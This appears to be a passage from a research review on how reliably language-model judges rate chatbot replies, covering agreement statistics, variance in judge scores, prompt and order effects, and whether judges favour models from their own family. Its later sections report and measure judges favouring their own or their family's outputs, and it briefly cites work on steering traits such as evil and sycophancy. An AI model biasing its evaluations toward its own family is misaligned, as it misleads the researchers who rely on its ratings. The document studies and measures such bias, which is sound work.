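Contreras also tested whether one underlying quality could explain all three sets of scores. If it did, the correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, but the difference is within sampling error. An earlier version of the analysis ruled out a single quality, but that result did not hold after Contreras corrected a scoring mistake.

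If the bias is real, comparing the judges with one another wouldn't reveal it, because they would all share it. The finding is about how well a reply fits the user's situation, so it applies to emotionality only by analogy. It is still a reason to be wary of using a model's description of its own warmth to confirm a judge's rating of that warmth.

### How much the replies differ

Some of the highest agreement comes from replies that researchers have pushed towards extremes. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed a model's apparent personality by adding a pattern associated with a trait to its internal activity. They used four strengths, from suppressing the trait to strongly amplifying it. As the strength rose, GPT-4.1-mini's average score for outgoingness went from 23 to 45, 85 and 98 out of 100.

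Three experts then rated 200 replies on a five-point scale, without knowing which strength had produced each reply. The replies covered ten traits and all four strengths. Two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each had an average correlation of 0.91 with the experts' mean score. The correlation was at least 0.87 for every trait.

A wide range of replies raises a correlation even if the raters are no more accurate. Suppose a person and a judge each make random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the replies' true scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the expected correlation between the two raters is:

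r = s² / (s² + 10²)

The four outgoingness averages have a standard deviation of about 30, which would give a correlation of 0.90. With errors of the same size, the correlation would be 0.50 if ordinary replies from one chatbot had a standard deviation of 10, and 0.20 if they had a standard deviation of 5.

The range of scores may not fully explain the results in *PERSONA*. Steering raised the average score for the self-interested trait only from 5 to 21 out of 100, yet the judges' ratings still correlated with the experts' at about 0.9. However, the experts rated answers to different questions, and those answers may have varied more. Feng and colleagues also averaged three experts' ratings, which removes some of the noise in the human scores. Each trait's correlation is based on only 20 replies, so a value of 0.90 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.96.

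The same study added Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare judges from three developers. For every trait and steering strength, the judges' average scores were within 3.4 points of one another. The judges agreed closely on how well the steering worked, but because these figures are also averages, they could still have differed on individual replies.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also used contrasting extremes. It studied when a model in training first develops internal patterns for traits such as evil and sycophancy. To find the pattern for evil, the researchers had the model continue stories about a character called Alex, described either as intent on causing harm or as having strong moral principles. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and clearly fit the intended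 description.

One study reports high agreement between its language-model judge and people. Repeating the procedure with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge gave nearly the same patterns, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 for each trait (1 means two patterns point in exactly the same direction). But each pattern is an average over many replies, so the patterns can match closely even if the judges disagree on some replies.

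Few replies appear to have been borderline. In one test, DeepSeek's evil scores for steered dialogue had a mean of 47.8 and a standard deviation of 48.8. With that mean, the standard deviation on a 100-point scale can't exceed about 50, and it gets this close to the limit only if nearly every reply scores near 0 or 100. Two judges are likely to agree on most replies in such a sample.

Researchers can make validation easier still by showing people only pairs in which the judge scored one reply below 20 and the other above 70. If people pick the same reply as the judge, that shows the judge can distinguish an obvious case of the trait from a clear absence of it, but not that it can score a mildly affectionate message accurately.

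The prompts in Contreras's study were closer to ordinary use, because they invited a behaviour without requiring it and nobody steered the models. This is probably one reason people and judges correlated at only 0.14 to 0.60 on single replies. Even these correlations may be higher than a random sample would give, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to include low, middle and high scores from the judges, and random replies would probably have varied less.

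Emotionality is easy to judge when one chatbot has been told to be cold and another to be warm. Reani and colleagues' correlation of 0.97 on empathic language came partly from a contrast like this. Ordinary chatbots mostly write replies between these extremes, and a judge that can tell cold from warm may still rank those replies poorly.

### What the statistic counts

Measured agreement for the same ratings can differ by tens of points depending on the statistic used. Norman and colleagues report that, for each of their 21 judges, exact agreement with people on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. They attribute the gap to kappa's correction for chance agreement.

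Chance explains only part of the gap between the judges' percentage agreement and their kappas. People and judges could prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie, and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. At that level, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the judges with roughly 85 per cent agreement had kappas of about 0.44 to 0.51.

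Much of the rest probably comes from ties, which kappa seems to include and exact agreement leaves out. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had 85 per cent exact agreement and a kappa of 0.49. If chance agreement was one third, that kappa implies about 66 per cent agreement across all pairs. Including ties would then lower the figure by about 19 points, and correcting for chance would lower it by another 17.

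The gap between percentage agreement and kappa is much smaller on RewardBench, another test of judges, where one answer in each pair is always labelled as better. Claude Opus 4.6 had 94 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.88 on this test.

The choice of statistic also affects how judges rank. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench by exact agreement but thirteenth by kappa. The choice of benchmark can matter even more. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.77 on RewardBench, 0.47 on MT-Bench and 0.28 on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers to difficult questions.

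All three benchmarks concern quality or correctness, so the size of these gaps doesn't apply to emotionality, but the problem with ties does. Researchers who study emotional language may drop messages that people found unclear or split evenly on. This makes the human labels cleaner and raises agreement, but it removes the messages on which the judge's reliability is most in doubt.

### Before comparing two figures

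Feng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, while Contreras reports 0.14 for deference. Both compare model judges with the average rating from a few people on single replies, so the statistic and the unit match, but almost everything else differs. One study used steered replies and expert raters, and the other used unsteered replies and paid online volunteers who had two practice examples. The studies also measured different traits. These results therefore do not show that GPT-4.1-mini is a better judge than the newer panel that Contreras used.

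A reader needs to know how researchers chose the replies, how widely the scores varied, whether each score is for one reply or an average, and which items they left out. The typical error in scale points is also useful. In the example with 10-point errors, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.20 as the replies became more alike, even though the errors stayed the same size.

A judge's agreement with people is also easier to interpret when we know how well people agreed with one another on the same items. In the role-play study by Ji and colleagues, the judge's kappa with each of three people was between 0.60 and 0.70, and the people's kappa with one another was 0.62. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, although its scores look mediocre on their own. The same scores would be poor if the people had agreed at 0.90.

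## Is the disagreement systematic or random?

Most of the disagreement between judges appears to be systematic. When the same judges rate the same material again, they largely repeat their differences, because one is stricter throughout or another rates a certain kind of message differently from the rest. Random variation is smaller overall, but it can be large on close calls, where a judge may give a different rating the second time. Averaging more ratings from the same judge reduces its random errors but not its systematic ones.

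### The parts of a rating

Suppose several judges score messages from several targets for emotionality, and each judge scores every message more than once. A simple model of the score that judge *j* gives to message *i* from target *t* on run *r* is:

yₜᵢⱼᵣ = μ + aₜ + mᵢ − sⱼ + bₜⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eₜᵢⱼᵣ

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Ratings needed to estimate it |
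|---|---|---|
| aₜ | How emotional target *t* is compared with other targets | Several targets, with many messages from each |
| mᵢ | How emotional message *i* is compared with its target's average | Several messages from each target |
| sⱼ | Severity of judge *j* | Several judges on the same messages |
| bₜⱼ | Judge-by-target effect: extra points that judge *j* gives to target *t* | Several judges and several targets |
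| cᵢⱼ | Judge-by-item effect: how judge *j* interprets message *i* in particular | Several judges on the same messages, with repeats |
| eₜᵢⱼᵣ | Noise that changes from run to run | The same judge on the same message, more than once |

A judge might give "I was so happy to hear from you" a low score because it is strict about everything (a high *s*), because it treats polite formulas as unemotional (a negative *c* for this message and others like it), or by chance. One score isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. If the judge scores the message low every time, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it scores other messages as high as the rest of the panel does, severity is an unlikely explanation too.

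Anand (2026) uses a similar model in *Ask Which, Not How Good* and points out that a study with only one run per judge can't separate interpretation from noise. A study with only one target can't distinguish a judge that is harsh only on that target from one that is harsh on every target.

The judge also has to generate a new answer each time a request is repeated. In Anand's study, the service that relayed the requests was saving responses, so 99.8 per cent of the repeated requests at first returned a stored copy of the judge's earlier answer. This would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

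This model cannot detect an error that the whole panel shares. If every judge mistakes length for warmth, for example, the model attributes the extra points to the messages and targets. It also measures each judge's severity only relative to the rest of the panel until researchers add human ratings.

### Three judges and two chatbots

An invented example shows how much a judge's severity alone can affect its ratings. Chatbot X expresses emotion in 20 per cent of its messages and chatbot Y in 30 per cent. Real studies don't have these true rates, but assuming them here makes the judges' errors visible.

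Each judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of emotional messages that it labels emotional, and its specificity is the share of unemotional messages that it labels unemotional. If a proportion *p* of a chatbot's messages are emotional, the judge will on average report:

reported rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported for X (true rate 20%) | Reported for Y (true rate 30%) | Y minus X |
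|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.98 | 13.6% | 19.4% | 5.8 points |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 24.0% | 31.0% | 7.0 points |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 43.0% | 49.5% | 6.5 points |

For judge A and chatbot X, the calculation is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.136. The judges disagree widely about how emotional each chatbot is, and C's figure for X is more than three times A's, but all three rank Y above X.

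Splitting the six percentages into the parts of the model shows why. Their average is 30.1. Judge A is 13.6 points below it, B is 2.6 below and C is 16.2 above. Chatbot X is 3.2 points below the average and Y is 3.2 above. Adding these effects to the average gives every entry in the table to within about 0.3 points, so there is almost no judge-by-target effect, and a judge's severity shifts the percentages for both chatbots without changing their order.

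However, all three judges understate the true gap of 10 points. Each judge's measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.58 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.65 for C. B's figure of 31.0 per cent for Y is close to the true rate only because B's errors nearly cancel. B misses emotion in 6 per cent of Y's messages and wrongly finds it in 7 per cent.

The shared ranking depends on each judge making errors at the same rates for both chatbots. Suppose X uses many stock polite phrases, which C counts as emotional, and Y uses fewer. C's specificity might then be 0.70 for X but 0.80 for Y. C would report 42.5 per cent for Y and 43.0 per cent for X, reversing the ranking. This is a judge-by-target effect. A judge's preference for its own model family, if it exists, would be another.

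The table also doesn't show whether the errors are random. Judge A could reach a sensitivity of 0.60 by always recognising the same 60 per cent of emotional messages, or by having a 60 per cent chance of recognising each one. Its reported rate for X would be 13.6 per cent in both cases. If A rated X's messages twice, every label would stay the same in the first case (assuming its false alarms are just as consistent), while about 13 per cent would change in the second. Taking A's most frequent label for each message over many runs would remove nearly all the errors in the second case but none in the first.

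### How large each part is

Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown of this kind for emotionality. The clearest breakdown comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 judges each scored 977 Portuguese exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Source of variation in scores | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-essay effect | 14.3% |
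| Noise between repeats | 7.8% |
| Essay question | 3.5% |
| Judge-by-question effect | 1.0% |

Two judges scoring the same essay can differ only through the four parts of the variance that involve the judge or the run, which together make up 39.8 per cent of the total. Of that share, 42 per cent comes from severity, 38 per cent from the judges' reactions to particular essays and questions, and 20 per cent from noise. About four-fifths of the disagreement, measured as variance, would therefore remain however many repeated scores were averaged for each judge. Two judges typically differ by about 139 points on one essay, and unlimited repetition would reduce that only to about 125.

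Of the 12 judges, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below. But all 12 correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a judge's correlation does not indicate its severity.

A judge's severity can differ between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores that averaged 133 points lower than those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that switched judges halfway through a study of chatbot warmth could easily mistake such a drop for a change in the chatbots.

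These shares depend on how the study was run. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by human score before sampling them, and notes that sampling without this step would probably give essays a larger share and judges a smaller one. The judges also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their answers. This randomness produced at least 38 per cent of the repeat noise for every judge tested, and all of it for one.

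Judges sometimes disagree mainly about which outputs are better, rather than about how severely to score them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for public-sector work in German, had judges from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral rate the same outputs. Agreement on the scores was low, and the judges' rank correlations were nearly as low. If the judges had differed only in severity, they would have ranked the outputs in the same order.

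Hate speech is closer to emotionality, because readers can reasonably disagree about it. *Rating the Raters* had nine judges answer ten questions about each social media comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. All nine found hatefulness more readily than the typical human rater, but the gap varied by question. They were especially quick to apply the overall label "hate speech", but generally less likely than their overall severity would predict to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. The largest disagreements suggest that the judges took the severe questions more literally than people did.

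The judges' thresholds also depended on which group a comment was about. All nine found hatefulness more readily in comments about Muslims than their general severity would predict, and most found it less readily in comments about gay people. Of 126 combinations of judge and group, 82 showed a statistically significant shift. The study had only one answer per judge for each comment, so it can't measure noise, but random errors alone would not produce so many consistent shifts. A judge of emotionality might similarly have different thresholds for a chatbot that talks about grief and one that talks about football.

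The judge-by-target effect is the most troublesome part for anyone comparing chatbots, because it recurs in every message from a target. With one judge and unlimited messages, the reliability of the comparison approaches a ceiling:

maximum reliability = variance between targets / (variance between targets + judge-by-target variance)

Anand estimated this ceiling from 350,000 ratings, mostly of general quality on a scale from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench prompts, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.80 for the six current models alone. On three other sets of prompts, the ceiling for the current models was between 0.83 and 0.93. So even with unlimited MT-Bench prompts, about a fifth of the variation in a current judge's average scores would come from that judge scoring particular targets unusually high or low.

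The ceiling also depends on what the judges are asked to do. Replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised it from 0.62 to 0.80 on the same prompts. It rose to 0.986 when judges chose between two replies instead of scoring one, though this estimate comes from only 11 targets. Judges may agree on which of two chatbots is better while disagreeing on their scores.

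### Seeing the same thing and choosing differently

The judge-by-item term shows only that two judges responded differently to a message. They may have detected different features in it, or detected the same features and weighted them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations, which it calls perception and prioritisation.

Twenty-one judges each chose the better reply in 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. Separately, they compared the replies in each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. The attribute comparisons took 182.7 million requests, because each attribute had its own request and the judges saw each pair in both orders.

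When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9 per cent when they chose the same winner. These averages leave out two small judges that tended to pick the second reply. With all 21 judges, the figure for different winners was 83.6 per cent.

In one case, 19 judges compared two replies that each offered a home workout plan. Eight preferred the first and 11 the second. All 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found the first more insightful. The judges apparently saw the same trade-off between specificity and insight but resolved it differently.

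To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a model that predicts a judge's overall choice from its attribute comparisons:

probability of choosing the first reply = σ(k + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each *d* is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in the first reply, −1 if it found more in the second, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. The weights *w* show how strongly each attribute predicts the choice, *k* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability.

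The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.609. Estimation error can't explain much of the disagreement, because the weights of simulated judges with identical priorities correlated at 0.944. When Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights from separate halves of the data, reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986, so the differences between judges are systematic. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The weights describe a judge's choices, but not necessarily how it arrives at them.

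Judges agreed much less on some important attributes. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which reply was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for harmfulness. Some of the lowest agreement was on attributes that have a right answer. Judging accuracy takes knowledge of the subject, but a judge can often tell from the wording alone that one reply is wordier or more enthusiastic.

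The figure of 85.9 per cent also covers only the clearest comparisons, because it includes an attribute only if both judges named a reply and stuck to it when the order changed. This happened in about 22 per cent of cases where the judges chose different winners. Agreement fell to 69.5 per cent with a single answer from each judge and no order check. When Cao and colleagues counted "no clear difference" as an answer, chance-corrected agreement was lower on attributes than on overall choices. Judges largely agree on obvious differences, but they often disagree about whether there is a difference worth reporting.

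A further test suggests that judges disagree partly because they perceive attributes differently, not only because they weight them differently. A judge's own attribute comparisons and weights predicted its overall choices 82.2 per cent of the time. Substituting another judge's weights lowered this to 79.9 per cent, while substituting another judge's attribute comparisons lowered it to 73.9 per cent. These figures don't show which cause is bigger, because the two substitutions aren't equally large changes.

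If judges' priorities differ in a stable way, researchers should be able to adjust for them. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from reference labels, which came from people, other models or benchmarks. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with these labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain fell from 5.49 to 3.99 points when one dataset, whose labels were easy to predict from style, was excluded.

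Some of the improvement may also come from reduced noise, because the reweighted verdict combines 87 attributes, each judged in both orders, whereas the original verdict was a single answer. But reweighting can make a judge's verdicts match the wrong preferences. Preferring the wordier reply matched the labels 79 per cent of the time in one dataset and only 27 per cent in another, so the right weights depend on whose preferences the researcher wants to match.

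Choosing the better of two replies differs from rating emotionality because the judge has to balance dozens of qualities rather than assess one. It also requires no threshold, so a judge's severity has little effect. The study's closest results are for warmth and empathy. Judges who chose different winners agreed about 90 per cent of the time on which reply was warmer or more empathetic, but for empathy, both judges gave a clear and stable answer in only about 5 per cent of comparisons. These results are weak evidence of whether judges would give the same label to a mildly empathetic message.

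Something like prioritisation could still affect ratings of emotionality. Two judges might both notice a feeling word, an exclamation mark and a conventional greeting in "so happy to hear from you!", yet disagree about whether the feeling word still counts as emotional when it is part of a conventional greeting. Asking about each cue separately would show whether the judges notice the same cues but weigh them differently.

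### How steady a single judge is

Some apparent disagreement between judges comes from individual judges being inconsistent with themselves. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. Repeating the run with the same instructions and the temperature at zero, to minimise randomness, changed the outcome (a win, a loss or a tie) on 21.2 per cent of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes went in both directions. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

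The changes were concentrated on close calls. The outcome changed on 43 per cent of prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but on about 5 per cent of those with the clearest winners. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two smaller OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of closely matched replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the judge's most frequent one. A few very unstable pairs raised that average, and the figure for the typical pair was about 5 per cent. In a study of emotionality, verdicts on mildly emotional messages would probably be the unstable ones.

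This noise limits how well different judges can be expected to agree. Yorke found a chance-corrected agreement of 0.763 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1, compared with 0.435 to 0.549 between GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in earlier single runs. The fair baseline for those lower figures is therefore 0.763 rather than perfect agreement. The remaining gap is considerable, which is a sign of systematic differences between the judges.

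AnthroBench's labels contain less of this noise because each is a judge's most frequent answer out of three. The remaining disagreement is therefore likely to be mostly about thresholds and interpretation.

The effect of changing the instructions is harder to classify as systematic or random. A phrasing may happen to push a judge's answers in one direction, but it does so on every run, so in a study that uses a single prompt it behaves like a systematic error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in how a model generates its answer, and that finding the effect of wording requires testing several wordings.

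In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of wording from random noise by giving 25 judges the same item under two equivalent instructions, using each instruction twice. They then subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself under identical instructions from its disagreement across the two wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, roughly three times the loss on the next most affected task. The other three tasks offered only two possible answers. Emotionality scores may be similarly sensitive to wording, although coherence is a different property.

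Larger changes to the instructions can make a judge more consistent while also changing its verdicts, so high repeatability doesn't show that a judge is applying the intended standard. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, and dropped some other instructions, only 5.6 per cent of outcomes changed on a repeat. But 41.6 per cent differed from those under the original instructions, mostly because the judge called many more ties.

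Order also affects judges' decisions. In Anand's pairwise test, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. The advantage varied between models and reached 25 points for one, so a study that always shows one chatbot first could get the ranking wrong. Showing each pair in both orders largely solves this. Rating single messages avoids the problem, but question order can still affect the ratings. When *Rating the Raters* reversed its ten questions so that the one about genocide came first, four of the nine judges became significantly stricter about calling comments hateful. Asking about consciousness before warmth might likewise change the warmth ratings.

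The rating scale is another source of instability. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six judges score the same material from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. They converted the scores to a common range and measured how well each judge agreed with itself across the three scales, using the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation. The average correlation was 0.949 for toxicity and 0.958 for moral choices, but only 0.740 for the quality of open-ended answers from MT-Bench. On that last task, Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.868, while the much smaller Mistral 7B had only 0.479.

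The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so noise probably explains some of the inconsistency. The quality scores may also have been bunched together, which would lower the intraclass correlation. The panel's average score typically differed from the human average by 8.5 per cent of the 0-to-5 scale for MT-Bench answers and 13.0 per cent for toxicity. Yet the intraclass correlation with people was lower for MT-Bench (0.517) than for toxicity (0.862).

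Across all the tasks, the judges agreed best with people on the 0-to-5 scale (0.853) and worst on the 0-to-10 scale (0.805), but on MT-Bench alone the 0-to-10 scale did best. Li and colleagues didn't test emotionality, and their results don't clearly predict how the choice of scale would affect its ratings. Emotionality is a matter of degree, like quality, but a judge can often point to the words that express it, as with toxicity. Until someone tests this directly, a score of 3 out of 5 for emotionality in one study shouldn't count as equal to 60 out of 100 in another, even from the same judge.

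## Do judges favour models of their own family?

Some judges favour models from their own family, usually by a few percentage points, while others show no preference or mark their own family down. Nearly all the evidence comes from ratings of quality. The only test on emotional conversation, a small one in which GPT-4o rated itself, showed no favouritism. For claims of personhood, it is unclear what "favour" would even mean, because a higher score isn't plainly better.

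Family preference is one kind of judge-by-target effect. A judge can easily appear to favour its own family when that family's replies are better or when the judge rates every target generously.

### Separating favour from quality

If a judge from the Qwen family picks Qwen's replies more often than other models', it may be favouring its own family, or Qwen's replies may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell these explanations apart when judges choose between two replies.

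The study used four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared the replies of every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, which makes 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge rated its own replies. A reply earned one point if the judge chose it in both orders. If the judge's choice changed with the order, each reply earned half a point.

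Let P(j, c) be the average points that judge family *j* gives to target family *c*. Each comparison shares out exactly one point, so every judge's average is 0.5 and severity drops out. That leaves:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b꜀ + gⱼ꜀

Here *b* is the general strength of a family's replies as judged by the whole panel, and *g* is the extra support the family gets from a particular judge. This *g* is the judge-by-target effect, which was written as *b* in the earlier model of scores. Both *b* and *g* are deviations from an average, so the four values of *b* sum to zero, as do the four values of *g* for any one judge or any one target.

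The obvious test keeps the judge fixed. It takes the judge's support for its own family and subtracts its average support for the other three. Since the other three values of *b* sum to −b, and the other three values of *g* to −g, the result is:

(b + g) − (−b − g)/3 = (4/3)(b + g)

The strength of the replies is still in the answer. The better test keeps the target fixed and changes the judge. It takes the support a family gets from its own judge and subtracts the average support it gets from the other three judges:

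(b + g) − (3b − g)/3 = (4/3)g

Now *b* has gone. The two tests give very different pictures of the same data:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Same target, different judges: (4/3)g | Same judge, different targets: (4/3)(b + g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +5.8 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16.0 points |
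| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +5.7 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges each favour their own family by 7.6 points. Comparing the scores a single judge gives to different families makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look impartial, because the panel as a whole rated Qwen's replies highest and Yi's lowest.

The average lift was 6.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). That is large next to the median gap of about one point between neighbouring models at the top of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots, although the two figures measure different things.

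The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Judges switched their choice in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order changed, and every switch counts as a tie, which makes any preference look smaller. The lift was 21.1 points among pairs where the judge did not switch, but a disproportionate share of those pairs came from judges that switched less often, such as Qwen's. Without the Qwen judge, the overall lift fell to 3.7 points. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave an overall lift of 6.6 points, though the lifts for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly above zero.

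Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human preferences. Two annotators compared 400 pairs without knowing the sources and agreed on 266, of which 248 had verdicts from all four judges. Adding the human preferences to a statistical model of the verdicts raised the same-family coefficient only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because controlling for quality could hardly have shrunk the effect, whatever people had preferred. All four judges rated every reply, and exactly one of them came from the reply's own family, whether the reply was good or bad. A better test would take the pairs in which people preferred the rival's reply and check whether the same-family judge still supported its family's reply more than the other judges did.

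Unlike its quality, a reply's predictability depends on the judge. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and these judges gave about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Adding predictability to the statistical model cut the same-family coefficient by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116. This reduced the advantage of a same-family reply from 35 per cent higher odds to 12 per cent.

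Judges may therefore favour text that they find familiar. But the 61 per cent is not the share of the preference that familiarity causes, because predictability is so closely correlated with family that it may reflect other things related models share, such as standards for a good answer. Testing whether familiarity causes the preference would require changing how predictable a reply is while holding its quality constant.

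### Removing severity from direct ratings

Yes/no labels and scores need one more step, because nothing forces the judges to the same average. A double difference removes both severity and real differences between targets:

(family judge on own target − family judge on other target) − (other judges on own target − other judges on other target)

In the invented example, judges A, B and C rate chatbots X and Y, whose true rates of emotional messages are 20 and 30 per cent. C reported 43.0 per cent for X and 49.5 per cent for Y, while A and B averaged 18.8 and 25.2 per cent. The double difference is (43.0 − 49.5) − (18.8 − 25.2), or −0.1 points, so C rates the two chatbots about as far apart as the other judges do, even though it flags far more messages.

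Now suppose C comes from X's developer and recognises X's stock phrases, so it wrongly flags only 10 per cent of X's unemotional messages instead of 30 per cent. Its rate for X falls to 27.0 per cent (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10), and the double difference becomes (27.0 − 49.5) − (18.8 − 25.2), or −16.1 points.

Comparing the judges on X alone would wrongly suggest that C finds X unusually emotional, because C's 27.0 per cent is still well above the 18.8 per cent from A and B.

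C has become more accurate about X, since 27 is closer to the true 20 than 43 was. But its comparison of the chatbots has become worse, because it now puts them 22.5 points apart when the true gap is 10. A double difference can detect unequal treatment, but it can't show which target the judge is treating correctly. The same −16.1 could arise if C were flagging too many of Y's messages. We would need human labels or more targets to tell which explanation is right.

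### The effect varies with the judge and the task

Human ratings can also take the place of the other judges. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts and then score all the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and conciseness. Three trained people scored the same answers. The researchers then fitted a model of this form:

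judge's score = judge's severity + slope × human score + bonus for own output + bonus for own family + adjustment for the quality rated + error

GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. How much a judge favoured its own output depended on the quality being rated. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers most on logical correctness. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down on faithfulness to the source text, a quality on which people saw little difference between models. In the stronger cases, self-preference was typically about 0.02, on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1. That is small, but it can change which of two strong models ranks higher.

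Noise in the human scores could produce some of this apparent favouritism. The human raters' alpha averaged only 0.28, so the regression controls for quality imperfectly, and a judge can appear to favour its own family if that family's answers are better than average. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges outside the family, which makes noise a less likely explanation. They also excluded requests they considered overly subjective, such as telling a joke, so the size of the effect may be different for emotionality.

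The same family can even switch direction between tasks. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to judge feedback written by smaller models from the same families. Like Awuni and colleagues, they held the target fixed and compared judges. Their results, in percentage points of win rate, were:

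| Judge | Feedback from Gemma | Feedback from Llama | Feedback from Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +3.80 | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama | −4.15 | +2.63 | +1.52 |
| Qwen | +0.35 | +2.43 | −2.78 |

The Gemma and Llama judges rated their own families more favourably than the other judges did, but the Qwen judge rated its own family less favourably. The largest figure in the table is for a judge rating another family. Stahl and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so any of these figures could be partly noise.

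Yet the judges came from the same generations of the same families as in *Who Judges Matters*, where Qwen's lift was +7.6 points. The results may differ because much of the feedback came from versions that Stahl and colleagues had trained further, which may have shifted their wording away from the family's usual style.

### Is the family's output simply better?

When a judge prefers a reply from a model in its own family, that reply may in fact be better. Most tests of this possibility concern self-preference, where a judge rates its own output.

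*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of a judge's replies by the majority verdict of three strong models from other families. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own replies to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3 per cent of the time. The three outside models preferred Qwen's replies 54.5 per cent of the time, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own replies. A comparison with the Llama judge alone would have made Qwen look biased towards itself, because Llama preferred Qwen's replies only 50.0 per cent of the time.

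By the same method, small models appear to favour themselves much more than large ones do. The excess was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. But the small model's excess may come mostly from poor judging. If outside models gave it 5 per cent of the wins against a 70-billion-parameter rival, and it judged the same pairs at random, it would give itself 50 per cent and appear to favour itself by 45 points. The excess is evidence of self-preference only if it is larger than the excess an equally weak judge from another family would give the small model on the same pairs.

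Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Two benchmark models scored replies out of 10, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then measured how often each of 20 judges chose its own reply in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often that judge chose a designated reply in similar pairs written by other models.

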